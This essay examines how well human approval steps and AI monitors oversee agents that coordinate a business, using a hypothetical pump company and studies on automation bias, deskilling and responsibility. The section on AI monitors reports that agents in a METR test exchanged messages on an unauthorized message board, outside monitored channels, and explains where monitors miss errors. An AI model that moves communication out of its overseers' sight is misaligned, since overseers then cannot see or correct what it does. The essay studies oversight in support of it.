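A company can have an approval step with very little oversight in it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a case from US health insurance. A system called PXDX, which was much simpler than an AI agent, compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

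Cigna's doctors had the formal authority to overturn a denial and presumably the medical knowledge to judge one. But former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not look at patient records, so they lacked the information they needed. They also lacked the time. Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, while spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours.

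Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the program to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The company later said that the software checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care.

Part of this reply is reasonable. Software can reliably check whether a billing code matches a published list, and a doctor adds little by checking again. An error also does less harm when the patient has already had the test, though she may still get the bill. This supports automating decisions on simple claims, but it doesn't show that the doctors were overseeing the software. A patient who hears that a doctor reviewed her claim would expect more than a signature on a batch. Whether such a review satisfies the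 law is a separate question.

### The argument for an approval step

Many companies would answer the worries about lost information and hidden errors by pointing out that a person still approves the important actions. The argument behind this answer has five steps:

1. A person reviews every important action before it takes effect.
2. What she sees contains the evidence she needs.
3. She pays enough attention to notice an error if there is one.
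4. She has good reason to make the effort, and to say no.
5. Therefore, an action that takes effect has passed the judgment of a competent person.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. They may well be at a small company with a dozen orders a day and an experienced clerk. The second premise fails whenever the approver reads only a summary that leaves out the "if", or a record that matches four others only because they were copied from it. The other three premises can fail even when the approver has complete evidence.

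### How much one person can read

Suppose the pump company's agents exchange 2,000 messages a day. An employee who spends six hours a day on review, at two minutes per message, can read 180 of them, or 9 percent. Reading everything would take more than eleven such reviewers, who might well cost more than the agents save. If one reviewer tries to approve all 2,000 alone, she has 10.8 seconds for each.

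If she picks messages at random, she has a 9 percent chance of reading the one that turned the customer's email into a firm order. Four later messages repeat the false order, but they were written from the false record or from each other, so reading them wouldn't tell her much. Her chance of catching the error is therefore lower than the 38 percent chance (1 − 0.91⁵) that she reads at least one of the five.

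Checking work at random is not the best use of a reviewer's time. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that rechecking reliable work leaves less time for fragile work. The paper compares this to a problem in communications engineering, where a sender with limited power puts more of it into the channels that will benefit most. It also separates two decisions that companies tend to treat as one: how much of a type of work agents may handle at all, and how reviewers should divide their effort within that limit.

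If 200 of the 2,000 messages create or change an order, the reviewer could read 90 percent of those and none of the rest. A better option is a rule that sends her every order larger than a month's sales, so the order for 4,000 pumps would reach her the same morning. A size limit would not catch small, recurring errors, such as a slightly wrong price on every order. Someone also has to identify the fragile work before anyone can direct attention to it, and identifying it is a large part of deciding which hand-offs should keep a person.

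Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many agents one person can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says researchers still need to establish this number, and specifies that the expert should be able to supervise that many agents without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Two minutes of review per message is therefore only an assumption, and is probably too short if the reviewer has to open the customer's email each time.

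### Attention

Reading a message is also no guarantee of noticing what is wrong with it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She also noted that a computer may weigh more factors, and do it faster, than the operator can follow. The operator can then judge only whether a result looks acceptable. (The operator also loses practice at the task over the years, which is a slower problem.)

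Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted them.

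Expertise gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both got roughly 80 percent of cases right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got 20 percent right and the very experienced ones 46 percent. Even the very experienced radiologists did much worse after a wrong suggestion. They could also see the image itself, whereas the pump company's approver may have only a form.

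These experiments tested narrow automated aids, and people might be more careful with a language model they know makes things up. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives mixed support for this. In a randomized experiment, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labeling task. Participants who were skeptical of AI found more errors, while those who liked automation accepted too many suggestions.

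Participants also became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. Many approval screens work this way. Accepting the order for 4,000 pumps takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reason, finding the right quantity and waiting for the sales team to reply.

Oversight seems to weaken when work is difficult. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites studies in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. It also cites evidence that checking weakens under time pressure and mental load. A reviewer may therefore check ordinary orders on a quiet morning more carefully than difficult ones during the end-of-quarter rush.

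### When checking does not pay

Huang and colleagues show mathematically that oversight can fail even when the worker is entirely rational, not just when a reviewer is tired or credulous. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Checking takes effort, and she finds fewer errors with each additional bit of effort.

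Let *p* be the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand, *a* the AI's chance, and *c* the share of the AI's errors that she catches. If she delegates, the final result is right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *p*. The first term covers tasks the AI gets right, and the second covers errors she catches and fixes.

The worker and the company both want correct results, but they value them differently. In the illustration that Huang and colleagues use, a correct result is worth 8 to the worker and an error costs her 6. For the company, the figures are 14 and 12, and it bears only 30 percent of the cost of her effort. She is right 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI is right 65 percent of the time. Suppose doing the task by hand costs her 4 units of effort. Her payoff is then 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 4 = 0.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

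| | Correct results | Worker's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, checked by a good checker | 79% | 3.7 | 8.1 |

A worker who is good at checking can catch 53 percent of the AI's errors with little effort, so she chooses to check, and both she and the company are better off than before they had AI. A worker who is only a tenth as good at spotting errors for the same effort delegates everything unchecked, because for her any checking takes more effort than it is worth. Her payoff rises from 0.5 to 3.1, but the company's falls from 6.3 to 4.9. She skips checking because she bears all of the effort and only part of the loss from errors, not because she is lazy or mistaken about the AI.

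The switch to delegating can also be sudden. Suppose doing the task by hand takes this poor checker 1.3 units of effort instead of 4. Her payoff is then 3.2 by hand and 3.1 for delegating, so she does all of it by hand. If the effort rises to 1.5, her payoff by hand falls to 3.0 and she delegates everything, so correct results drop from 75 to 65 percent. A manager who had seen months of good work might not expect such a small increase in effort to have that effect.

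Improving the AI can have the same effect. With the effort back at 1.3, suppose the AI is right 70 percent of the time instead of 65. Delegating is then worth 3.8 to the worker, so she stops working by hand, and correct results fall from 75 to 70 percent. Once the AI is more accurate than she is, delegating improves results even without checks, so the danger is greatest while the AI is nearly as good as the people using it.

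*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. "Jagged" AI is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others that look much the same. A worker who saves effort by delegating will accept some loss to the organization, so she sometimes delegates when her employer would rather she didn't. The range of such cases widens as the AI's reliability becomes more uneven.

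Both are theoretical models, so they show how checking can collapse, but not how often it does. Huang and colleagues' main version assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that the worker knows how accurate the AI is, though they also examine versions without these assumptions. Professional pride or fear of an angry boss may lead real workers to check the AI's work. The model can represent these motives by making errors worse for the worker.

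In the example, with manual effort at 4, the poor checker would begin to check if the company raised her penalty for an error from 6 to more than 16, or if she became a little over twice as good at spotting errors. The second option seems more practical, since a company can make errors easier to spot by showing the customer's email next to the order record. Rewarding accuracy is less certain to help, since Beck and colleagues paid some of their participants according to performance and found no consistent effect.

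### The org-chart experiment

Some companies now give agents names, job titles and a place on the organizational chart. In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG ran a randomized experiment to test whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's work. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers who answered an initial survey, 857 took part in the experiment, and the researchers analyzed the 813 who passed an attention check.

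Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets with planted errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents, and only the stated source differed between groups. The first group read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. The second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on the organizational chart. The third group read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

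Overall, the label made no statistically significant difference to how well managers reviewed the documents. Managers in the tool group caught about 41 percent of the planted errors, and the other two groups caught about the same share. The managers rated their confidence in signing off at about 3.5 out of 5.

The 41 percent detection rate probably matters more than the labels to anyone relying on an approval step. The managers were experienced, and their only task for 20 minutes was to look for errors. However, the time limit was tight, and a planted error in a job description may be easier or harder to spot than a false order. If the pump company's reviewer reads 9 percent of messages and catches 41 percent of the errors in them, she finds fewer than 4 percent of all errors.

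The result that attracted attention came from the 23 percent of managers who said in the initial survey that their company already listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. Their review accuracy was 44 out of 100 with the "AI tool" label, and the "AI employee" label lowered it by about 7 points, a relative drop of 16 percent. Accuracy is measured by F1, which falls when a reviewer misses errors or flags correct passages. The share of errors caught fell from about 37 to 30 percent. These figures are from a preliminary draft of March 2026. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the July version also puts the drop at about 16 percent.

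This is weaker evidence than the overall result, partly because the subgroup is small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers belonged to it, there were only about 60 per label, so a few unusually careless or careful people could shift the average. The researchers also assigned the labels at random but could not do the same with employers. Companies that list agents tend to be larger, and their managers in the survey held somewhat lower positions. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not produce the same pattern, but the managers could still differ in ways nobody measured.

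The result could also be due to chance. Ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold carry a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false positive. Researchers guard against this by registering their main comparisons in advance. The public registration (Bedard 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) lists the labels and outcomes but doesn't mention a split by organizational chart. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned that split. Their explanation, that the label matters only where people find it believable, makes sense, but it would be good to see the result repeated with a few hundred managers from such companies.

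Much of the coverage left out the condition. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) states that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, without limiting this to companies that list agents. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, also gives the figure without the condition. People too can drop a qualification when they summarize, even at the firm that employs most of the researchers.

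### What happens when a second review has a cost

The experiment also tested whether managers would ask for another reviewer. When asking carried no penalty, 98 percent of the control group asked. In another version, managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Under these terms, only 45 percent of the control group asked.

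Since the average manager had caught about 41 percent, many who declined a second review would have gained by asking for one. Wiles and colleagues found that managers' choices in the control group fitted their performance only 58 percent of the time. Reviewers apparently don't know how much they have missed. A company that makes second reviews costly will probably lose some that it needs, but if they are free, nearly everything may go to the second reviewer, whose time is also limited to six hours a day.

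The "AI employee" label raised costly requests from 50 to about 72 percent in the subgroup of managers whose companies list agents. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road" because they no longer saw the work as theirs. According to HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, the researchers call this the "hot potato effect".

A more charitable explanation is that asking for help was more often the right choice for these managers, because they had caught fewer errors. Their choices did fit their performance better than those of managers who saw the "AI tool" label. But the company is then paying for two reviews because the first was worse, and the second helps only if that reviewer checks the work instead of assuming the first reviewer already has.

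### AI monitors

If people can't read enough, a company can use an AI monitor, which examines other agents' messages and actions and reports to a person. It can read all 2,000 messages, and it doesn't get bored after half an hour.

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 messages contain an error, and a monitor flags 80 percent of the faulty messages and 5 percent of the sound ones. The reviewer receives 16 faulty messages and 99 sound ones, which take her just under four hours to read. If she had read messages at random for a full day, she would have seen fewer than two faulty ones. If she recognizes 41 percent of the errors she reads, she now finds six or seven a day instead of fewer than one. Hiring more reviewers could not realistically match this improvement.

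The improvement depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the monitor flags 15 percent of the sound messages, the reviewer receives 313 messages and would need more than ten hours to review them. Even at 5 percent, 86 percent of the flagged messages are sound, so she may gradually learn to dismiss the flags and go back to clicking "approve," though on a shorter list.

The four faulty messages that the monitor misses each day are harder to deal with. In the example, the reviewer has time left to read about 65 unflagged messages a day. If she chose them at random, she would find one of the missed errors about every seven working days, provided she recognized it, so she would need months to estimate how much the monitor misses. Planting known errors among the messages would give her an answer sooner, but only about the kinds of error she thought to plant.

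Other monitors write a summary for the reviewer instead of passing on selected messages. She can then follow the whole company in ten minutes, but the summary is one more hand-off, and like the others it can lose conditions and doubts. She is less likely to notice the loss because she never sees the messages behind the summary. For the day of the false order, the summary might read: "2,000 messages reviewed. One unusually large order (4,000 pumps), consistent with sales record, forecast and production plan." This is all true, but it would reassure most readers about an order they should question.

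To catch this, a monitor would need the customer's email, just as a claim-checking tool would. It also helps if the monitor quotes the passage it relied on, links to the original, and lists the sources it did not check. The company has to decide whether the monitor may hold a message until a person reviews it. Xie and colleagues' tests suggest that detecting errors does little good if the messages go through anyway. But a monitor that can hold messages can also delay a genuine order on a Friday evening, when nobody is there to release it.

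Monitors can also read only the channels the company connects to them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July test had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board. Communication through ordinary channels can go unmonitored too. If the pump company's sales agent settles a delivery date with the customer's purchasing agent through the customer's web portal, the monitor may see only the resulting order.

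## Human understanding of the business

Every form of oversight relies on someone who knows the business well enough to notice when something is wrong. Understanding a business means being able to explain why it behaves as it does, predict how a change would affect it, and run it when the system fails.

Understanding a business is different from having access to information about it. A production planner with access to every record can look up that the pump company sold 1,000 pumps last month. If she also understands the business, she can explain why sales dip every August, predict that a rush order will delay two regular customers because every pump has to go through the same test bench, and write next week's schedule on paper if the agents are down. A planner who retired last year could probably still do most of this without seeing current records.

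A company can lose individual skill, which is what one person can do unaided. For example, a buyer who stops negotiating delivery times gradually loses her ability to judge which promises a supplier will keep.

It can also lose colleagues' shared understanding of how their work fits together, including their awareness of who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. The pump company could lose it even if all its employees stayed good at their own jobs, for example if the planner no longer knew that somebody in sales understands tenders.

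Finally, an organization can lose the capacity to take coordination back if the agents fail, become too expensive or start making too many mistakes. Taking it back requires skilled people who know one another's work, records they can read, and permission to use the systems. It also requires enough people, since three excellent planners can't replace agents that relay 2,000 messages a day.

### How people learn at the hand-offs

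Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, introduces tacit knowledge with Michael Polanyi's line "We know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*, 1966). Nobody has fully specified this knowledge, and people often learn it through immersion and practice. A sales manager who distrusts the phrase "would want about 4,000" may be unable to explain what made her suspicious. Language models can pick up some tacit knowledge from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, which helps the company's agents but doesn't teach the new planner.

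The organizational theorist Karl Weick argued that organizing is mainly sensemaking, his term for interpreting messages that have several plausible meanings. The basic unit of sensemaking is an exchange in which one person says something, a second responds, and the first adjusts.

Suppose the sales manager tells the planner about 4,000 pumps for a tender. The planner replies that this would fill the test bench for four months and asks whether the customer has signed. The sales manager says no and asks only how fast the company could deliver if it had to. In trying to settle an order, the planner has learned that customers talk about quantities before they have won anything, and the sales manager has learned that a large order can fill the test bench for months. When agents carry the message, the planner receives a finished schedule without having this conversation.

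Agents may also be less likely to start such exchanges. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models did less than people to make sure both sides understood each other. Current models may be better at this.

Junior staff may never get the years of practice that experienced staff had before the agents arrived. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that juniors lose the work that would develop their judgment, and that the gap goes unnoticed until a new kind of problem comes up. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, found that some juniors feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. One recruiter who let AI write screening questions described the work as "just reading from a prompter." Other recruiters had used AI to learn new skills.

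*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes Beane's research on a similar problem that arose in robotic surgery before generative AI. With the robot, the expert surgeon controlled the procedure from a console, so trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees developed their own ways to learn.

### Who would still question 4,000 pumps?

A spreadsheet formula can flag 4,000 as an unusual quantity, since the company sells 1,000 a month. Working out the reason for it is harder and takes an understanding of the business. It could be a typing error, a valuable new contract, a bid for a tender or a fraud, and each calls for a different response.

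At first, several people could work this out. The sales manager knows how this customer words its bids, and the buyer remembers an earlier "order" that disappeared when the customer lost a contract. If eight people have such knowledge and each has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any given year, an average of 3.5 would remain after five years (8 × 0.85⁵) and 1.6 after ten. There would also be a 17 percent chance that all eight had gone by year ten. Anyone who remained would have gone ten years without practice.

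The company might not notice the decline, because the agents would handle ordinary orders as well as before. A new planner could see a flag on the order for the 4,000 pumps, compare it with the forecast and the parts order, and find that all three agreed. She might still miss the problem, because she would never have met a customer that talked as though it had already won a tender.

Some loss of skill is acceptable. Yao notes that losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. Few large companies could still do their payroll by hand, and presumably few consider this a problem. But payroll follows fixed rules, and employees complain when their pay is wrong. Nobody would complain about a false order until the parts had arrived or the customer had denied placing it.

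### Learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning by giving 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. They randomly assigned half to work with an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (about 15 percentage points). That group was not significantly faster, although all its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether people can find errors in code and explain them. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and resolved them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. A planner who must find out why two records disagree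 probably learns in a similar way.

Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
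| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. Still, the table suggests that people can learn while using AI if they keep asking why.

The experiment was quite different from agent-run coordination. It lasted about an hour, involved people working alone, and measured whether they learned something new rather than whether they forgot what they already knew. Participants also had to ask for help, which at least made them think about the task, whereas at the pump company an order would pass from agent to agent without the planner asking anything. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be even greater with agents, but they didn't test this.

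Longer workplace studies have had more mixed results. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than a control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, though more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. Call center workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

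Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice looked more AI-assisted, for example because they solved more problems on the first attempt, improved somewhat more slowly. Yao found no clear effect among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao thinks these users used AI to help them practice, while many others had it solve the problems for them. This is plausible, but Yao could not observe AI use and inferred it from submission patterns.

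### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Evidence on people losing skills they already have is limited and comes mostly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes that study, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to detect polyps in late 2021. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. In the three months before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the next three months, the rate was 22.4 percent in the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

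The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the two groups differed somewhat. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, but others may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking during each colonoscopy, which could affect the result. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. In it, 13 Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 5,013 colonoscopies.

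| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary, which would be encouraging for a company that has to take work back from its agents.

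But doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies, and kept watching the screen while the AI marked possible polyps. The pump company's agents take over the whole hand-off, so its planner would stop practicing altogether. Coordination also involves several people, and knowledge of how customers word their bids may fade at a different rate from a visual skill.

Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without. If the AI is always on, patients could benefit even if their doctors are less skilled without it.

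### Companies that handed over their own coordination

Companies have outsourced core work for decades, often with good results. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) argues that much of the resistance to AI agents is a moral panic, since managers have always delegated and companies have always bought services. He argues that what matters is the task, the controls and who remains accountable.

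Spinellis gives Boeing's 787 as an example of outsourcing that went too far. Boeing had suppliers around the world build major sections of the aircraft and expected them to deliver complete assemblies. The program ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. He argues that Boeing had outsourced too much of the knowledge it needed to coordinate production, which made problems harder to see and fix at their source.

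The Boeing case is closer to the pump company's situation than any of the skill experiments, because the knowledge concerned how parts of the work fit together. But it is only one case, and Boeing blamed too many other innovations as well as too much outsourcing. Boeing's suppliers also employed people who understood their own sections, whereas the pump company may have no such people to call if agents run its relay.

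Human delegation can fail in the same way. At Barings Bank, Nick Leeson controlled both the trading and the back office that recorded it, and hid losses until the bank collapsed in 1995. The inquiry found that management had not understood the activity it had delegated. So even when people handle every hand-off, executives may not know how their company makes its money.

Evidence from companies that removed management layers seems weaker. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens to middle management when AI flattens your organization?* warns that employees withhold more bad news without a manager in between, that companies develop fewer future leaders, and that senior people are too distant to notice when a plan no longer matches reality. The article gives no figures for these effects. Fewer layers could also help, since an executive who hears directly from factory staff gets a less edited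 account. Removing one layer is also a milder change than letting agents take over relaying information, because the remaining managers still talk to each other.

### Teams that already work with agents

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research provide some of the closest field evidence. They studied two teams in 2026 and also described their own.

The first was a scientific team, and they followed four of its members. The team kept notes, data definitions and earlier work in a store that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team questions one at a time. Three people each gave a different answer to one question and had not known that they disagreed. Team members said they left these sessions with a clearer shared understanding. However, much of the discussion never entered the store, and when one member passed agent-written code to another, the reasons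 behind it often got lost.

The second was a machine learning team with seven participants. Its members often believed they were pursuing the same goal but understood its priorities differently, and they found out only at the next meeting. They reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis the team produced, which widened the gap between that output and what any one person understood.

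Lindley and colleagues call these cases illustrative, and there was no comparison team without AI. People misunderstood one another's priorities long before agents existed. Both teams also kept their meetings, where they cleared up most of the misunderstandings. A company that used agents to pass all information between people might well cancel those meetings to save time.

*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 152 software professionals who use AI tools, found a more favorable pattern. Those who used AI more in work that depends on expertise also consulted their colleagues more, and those who consulted colleagues more reported less fragmented knowledge on their teams. AI use was also associated with better communication, but not with how often people interacted.

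So using AI doesn't have to replace conversation. But the survey can't show that AI caused the extra consultation, since people who like asking questions may ask both colleagues and AI. It also covered AI tools that help developers with their work. But when agents relay information between people, a developer has fewer reasons to call the other person.

### The case for a record anyone can query

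The strongest argument against worrying about lost understanding is that people never understood the business very well. A manager knew her own department and a few colleagues, forgot a good deal, and took the rest with her when she resigned. Others could learn what she knew only if she had the time and willingness to tell them. Anyone can query a shared record, such as the world model Dorsey and Botha propose, at any hour, and it still contains last year's emails.

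McKinsey's Lilli system already gives junior employees direct answers to questions they would otherwise take to senior staff, according to *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). *Hivemind* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents record decisions and the reasons behind them while working with people. Colleagues' agents could then query those records, so nobody would have to write a handover document.

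At the pump company, a planner in her first week could look up the largest order in the company's history, every message from this customer, and the outcome of its earlier tenders within a minute. No human manager ever remembered all of that, and a junior planner would have hesitated to ask her for it. If the planner does look it up, the record protects the company better than the old relay through managers did.

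But she has to think of the question. The schedule shows 4,000 pumps, the parts are on order, and nothing prompts her to look up past tenders. An agent could ask instead, as it did in the scientific team. Each morning, it might ask the planner what evidence supports the largest order on the schedule. This would help and take little effort, but the questions in the scientific team were useful because the people knew enough to answer them. A planner who has never dealt with a tender might answer that the sales record lists a firm order.

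The record also leaves out whatever nobody wrote down. *Hivemind* acknowledges that its agents would capture only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces that surface when someone works with an AI system. A test bench operator who hears that a bearing is about to fail may never mention it to an agent. Companies could record more. Lindley and colleagues tried this with their own team, storing goals, plans and a transcript of every meeting, 186 transcripts in all by the time of writing. The written goals went out of date as the team's thinking changed, and the volume of material made it hard to know what common ground the agents were working from.

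Finally, the record is part of the system that may fail, so during an outage the planner can't query it to find out how to run the company without the system.

A queryable record seems better than a manager's memory for facts and history, which is reason enough to have one, but it is a poor substitute for people who know when an answer makes no sense. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* argues that companies have to keep the expertise that AI appears to replace, because they need it to check the AI's work.

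### Rotation, raw records and manual operation

Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." The usual proposals for companies are sensible but rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

Rotating people between departments mainly protects their shared understanding of the business. A planner who spends three months in sales learns how customers talk before they commit to anything, and whom to call later with questions about them. This works only if sales still has real work for her, since watching an agent answer customers for three months would teach her much less.

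Reading raw records takes less time. At 240 words a minute, the planner could read ten original customer messages of 300 words each week in about 13 minutes. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that she should do more than read. She could write down what she would have recorded for each message, then compare it with the agent's record and ask about any difference. She would still miss the phone calls and the arguments with colleagues.

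Having employees periodically coordinate the work by hand comes closest to preserving the company's ability to take it back from the agents. On a chosen day, employees do the hand-offs themselves, starting from the customers' original messages. The agents process the same messages in the background so the company can compare the two sets of records afterward.

The staff time needed depends on how much of the work people take over. If 200 messages a day create or change an order and each takes ten minutes by hand, the work would take about 33 hours, or a little over four people working eight hours each. A sample of 20 messages would take one person a little over three hours, so the company could do this every month. But the company can't tell from a sample whether its staff could cope with a real outage. To test that, people would occasionally need to handle all the messages for a full day,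 and somebody would have to decide which orders could wait.

Such a drill is meant to keep people in practice. It is a poor way to catch errors, because with one drill day in every 20 working days, the false order has a 5 percent chance of arriving on one. The practice probably helps experienced staff more than newcomers, since twelve days a year is very little time to learn a job. New planners may need to spend their first few months doing hand-offs manually, with an agent that explains and gives hints but doesn't supply the finished record. In a study of high school mathematics that Yao cites, students with ordinary access to ChatGPT did 17 percent worse on later exams without AI, while a tutor that gave hints avoided that loss.

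Companies should also test whether these measures work, because they can't tell from normal output. Yao suggests allowing AI during practice and banning it during evaluation. A planner's test could closely follow the definition of understanding by requiring her, without the agents, to explain why stock rose last month, predict how an order for 4,000 pumps would affect regular customers, and schedule one week by hand. The company as a whole could test itself against Spinellis's standard for outsourcing, which is to keep enough expertise to specify the work, integrate and assess the result, and replace the supplier if necessary.

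## Whether responsibility can go missing

Suppose the tender goes to a rival, and the pump company's warehouse is full of parts for 4,000 pumps that nobody ordered. Somebody will ask who is responsible, but the sales manager never saw the customer's email, and the designer of the workflow has never heard of this customer. Everyone can blame someone else, and they can all blame the sales agent. Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame in cases like this, while others think there are too many candidates.

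### Four meanings of "responsible"

Part of the confusion comes from the word, which covers several relations between a person and an outcome:

- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring the outcome about. The sales agent has it for the parts order, and so does the customer who wrote the email.
- Blameworthiness means having done wrong without a good excuse. It usually depends on what a person intended, knew and could control.
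- Accountability, the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, can pass from one person to another. A new head of sales can be accountable for an order that her predecessor's team recorded.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be penalized. A company can be liable for a harm even if nobody who works there deserves blame for it.

An agent can have causal responsibility without any other kind. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) quotes a manager from the org-chart study talking about an agent named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" An engineer could sensibly ask this to find the cause, but the answer can't settle who is accountable, because Kevin has no salary to lose and no money to repay a supplier.

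Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm before it happens. This can be missing for years without anyone noticing. If the designer assumes that sales staff check the agent's records, and the sales staff assume that the designer tested the agent, nobody is working to prevent errors, even if every order so far has been correct.

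### A gap, many hands and a crumple zone

Strictly, a "responsibility gap" is a harm for which, some argue, no person can fairly be held responsible. A more thorough investigation would not find a culprit, because there would be none. People often use the term more loosely, for any case where it is hard to name who should answer for a machine's error.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty in 1980, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, because programs are also the work of many people, and warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat. People may well be responsible in such cases, but outsiders can't identify them or tell how much each contributed.

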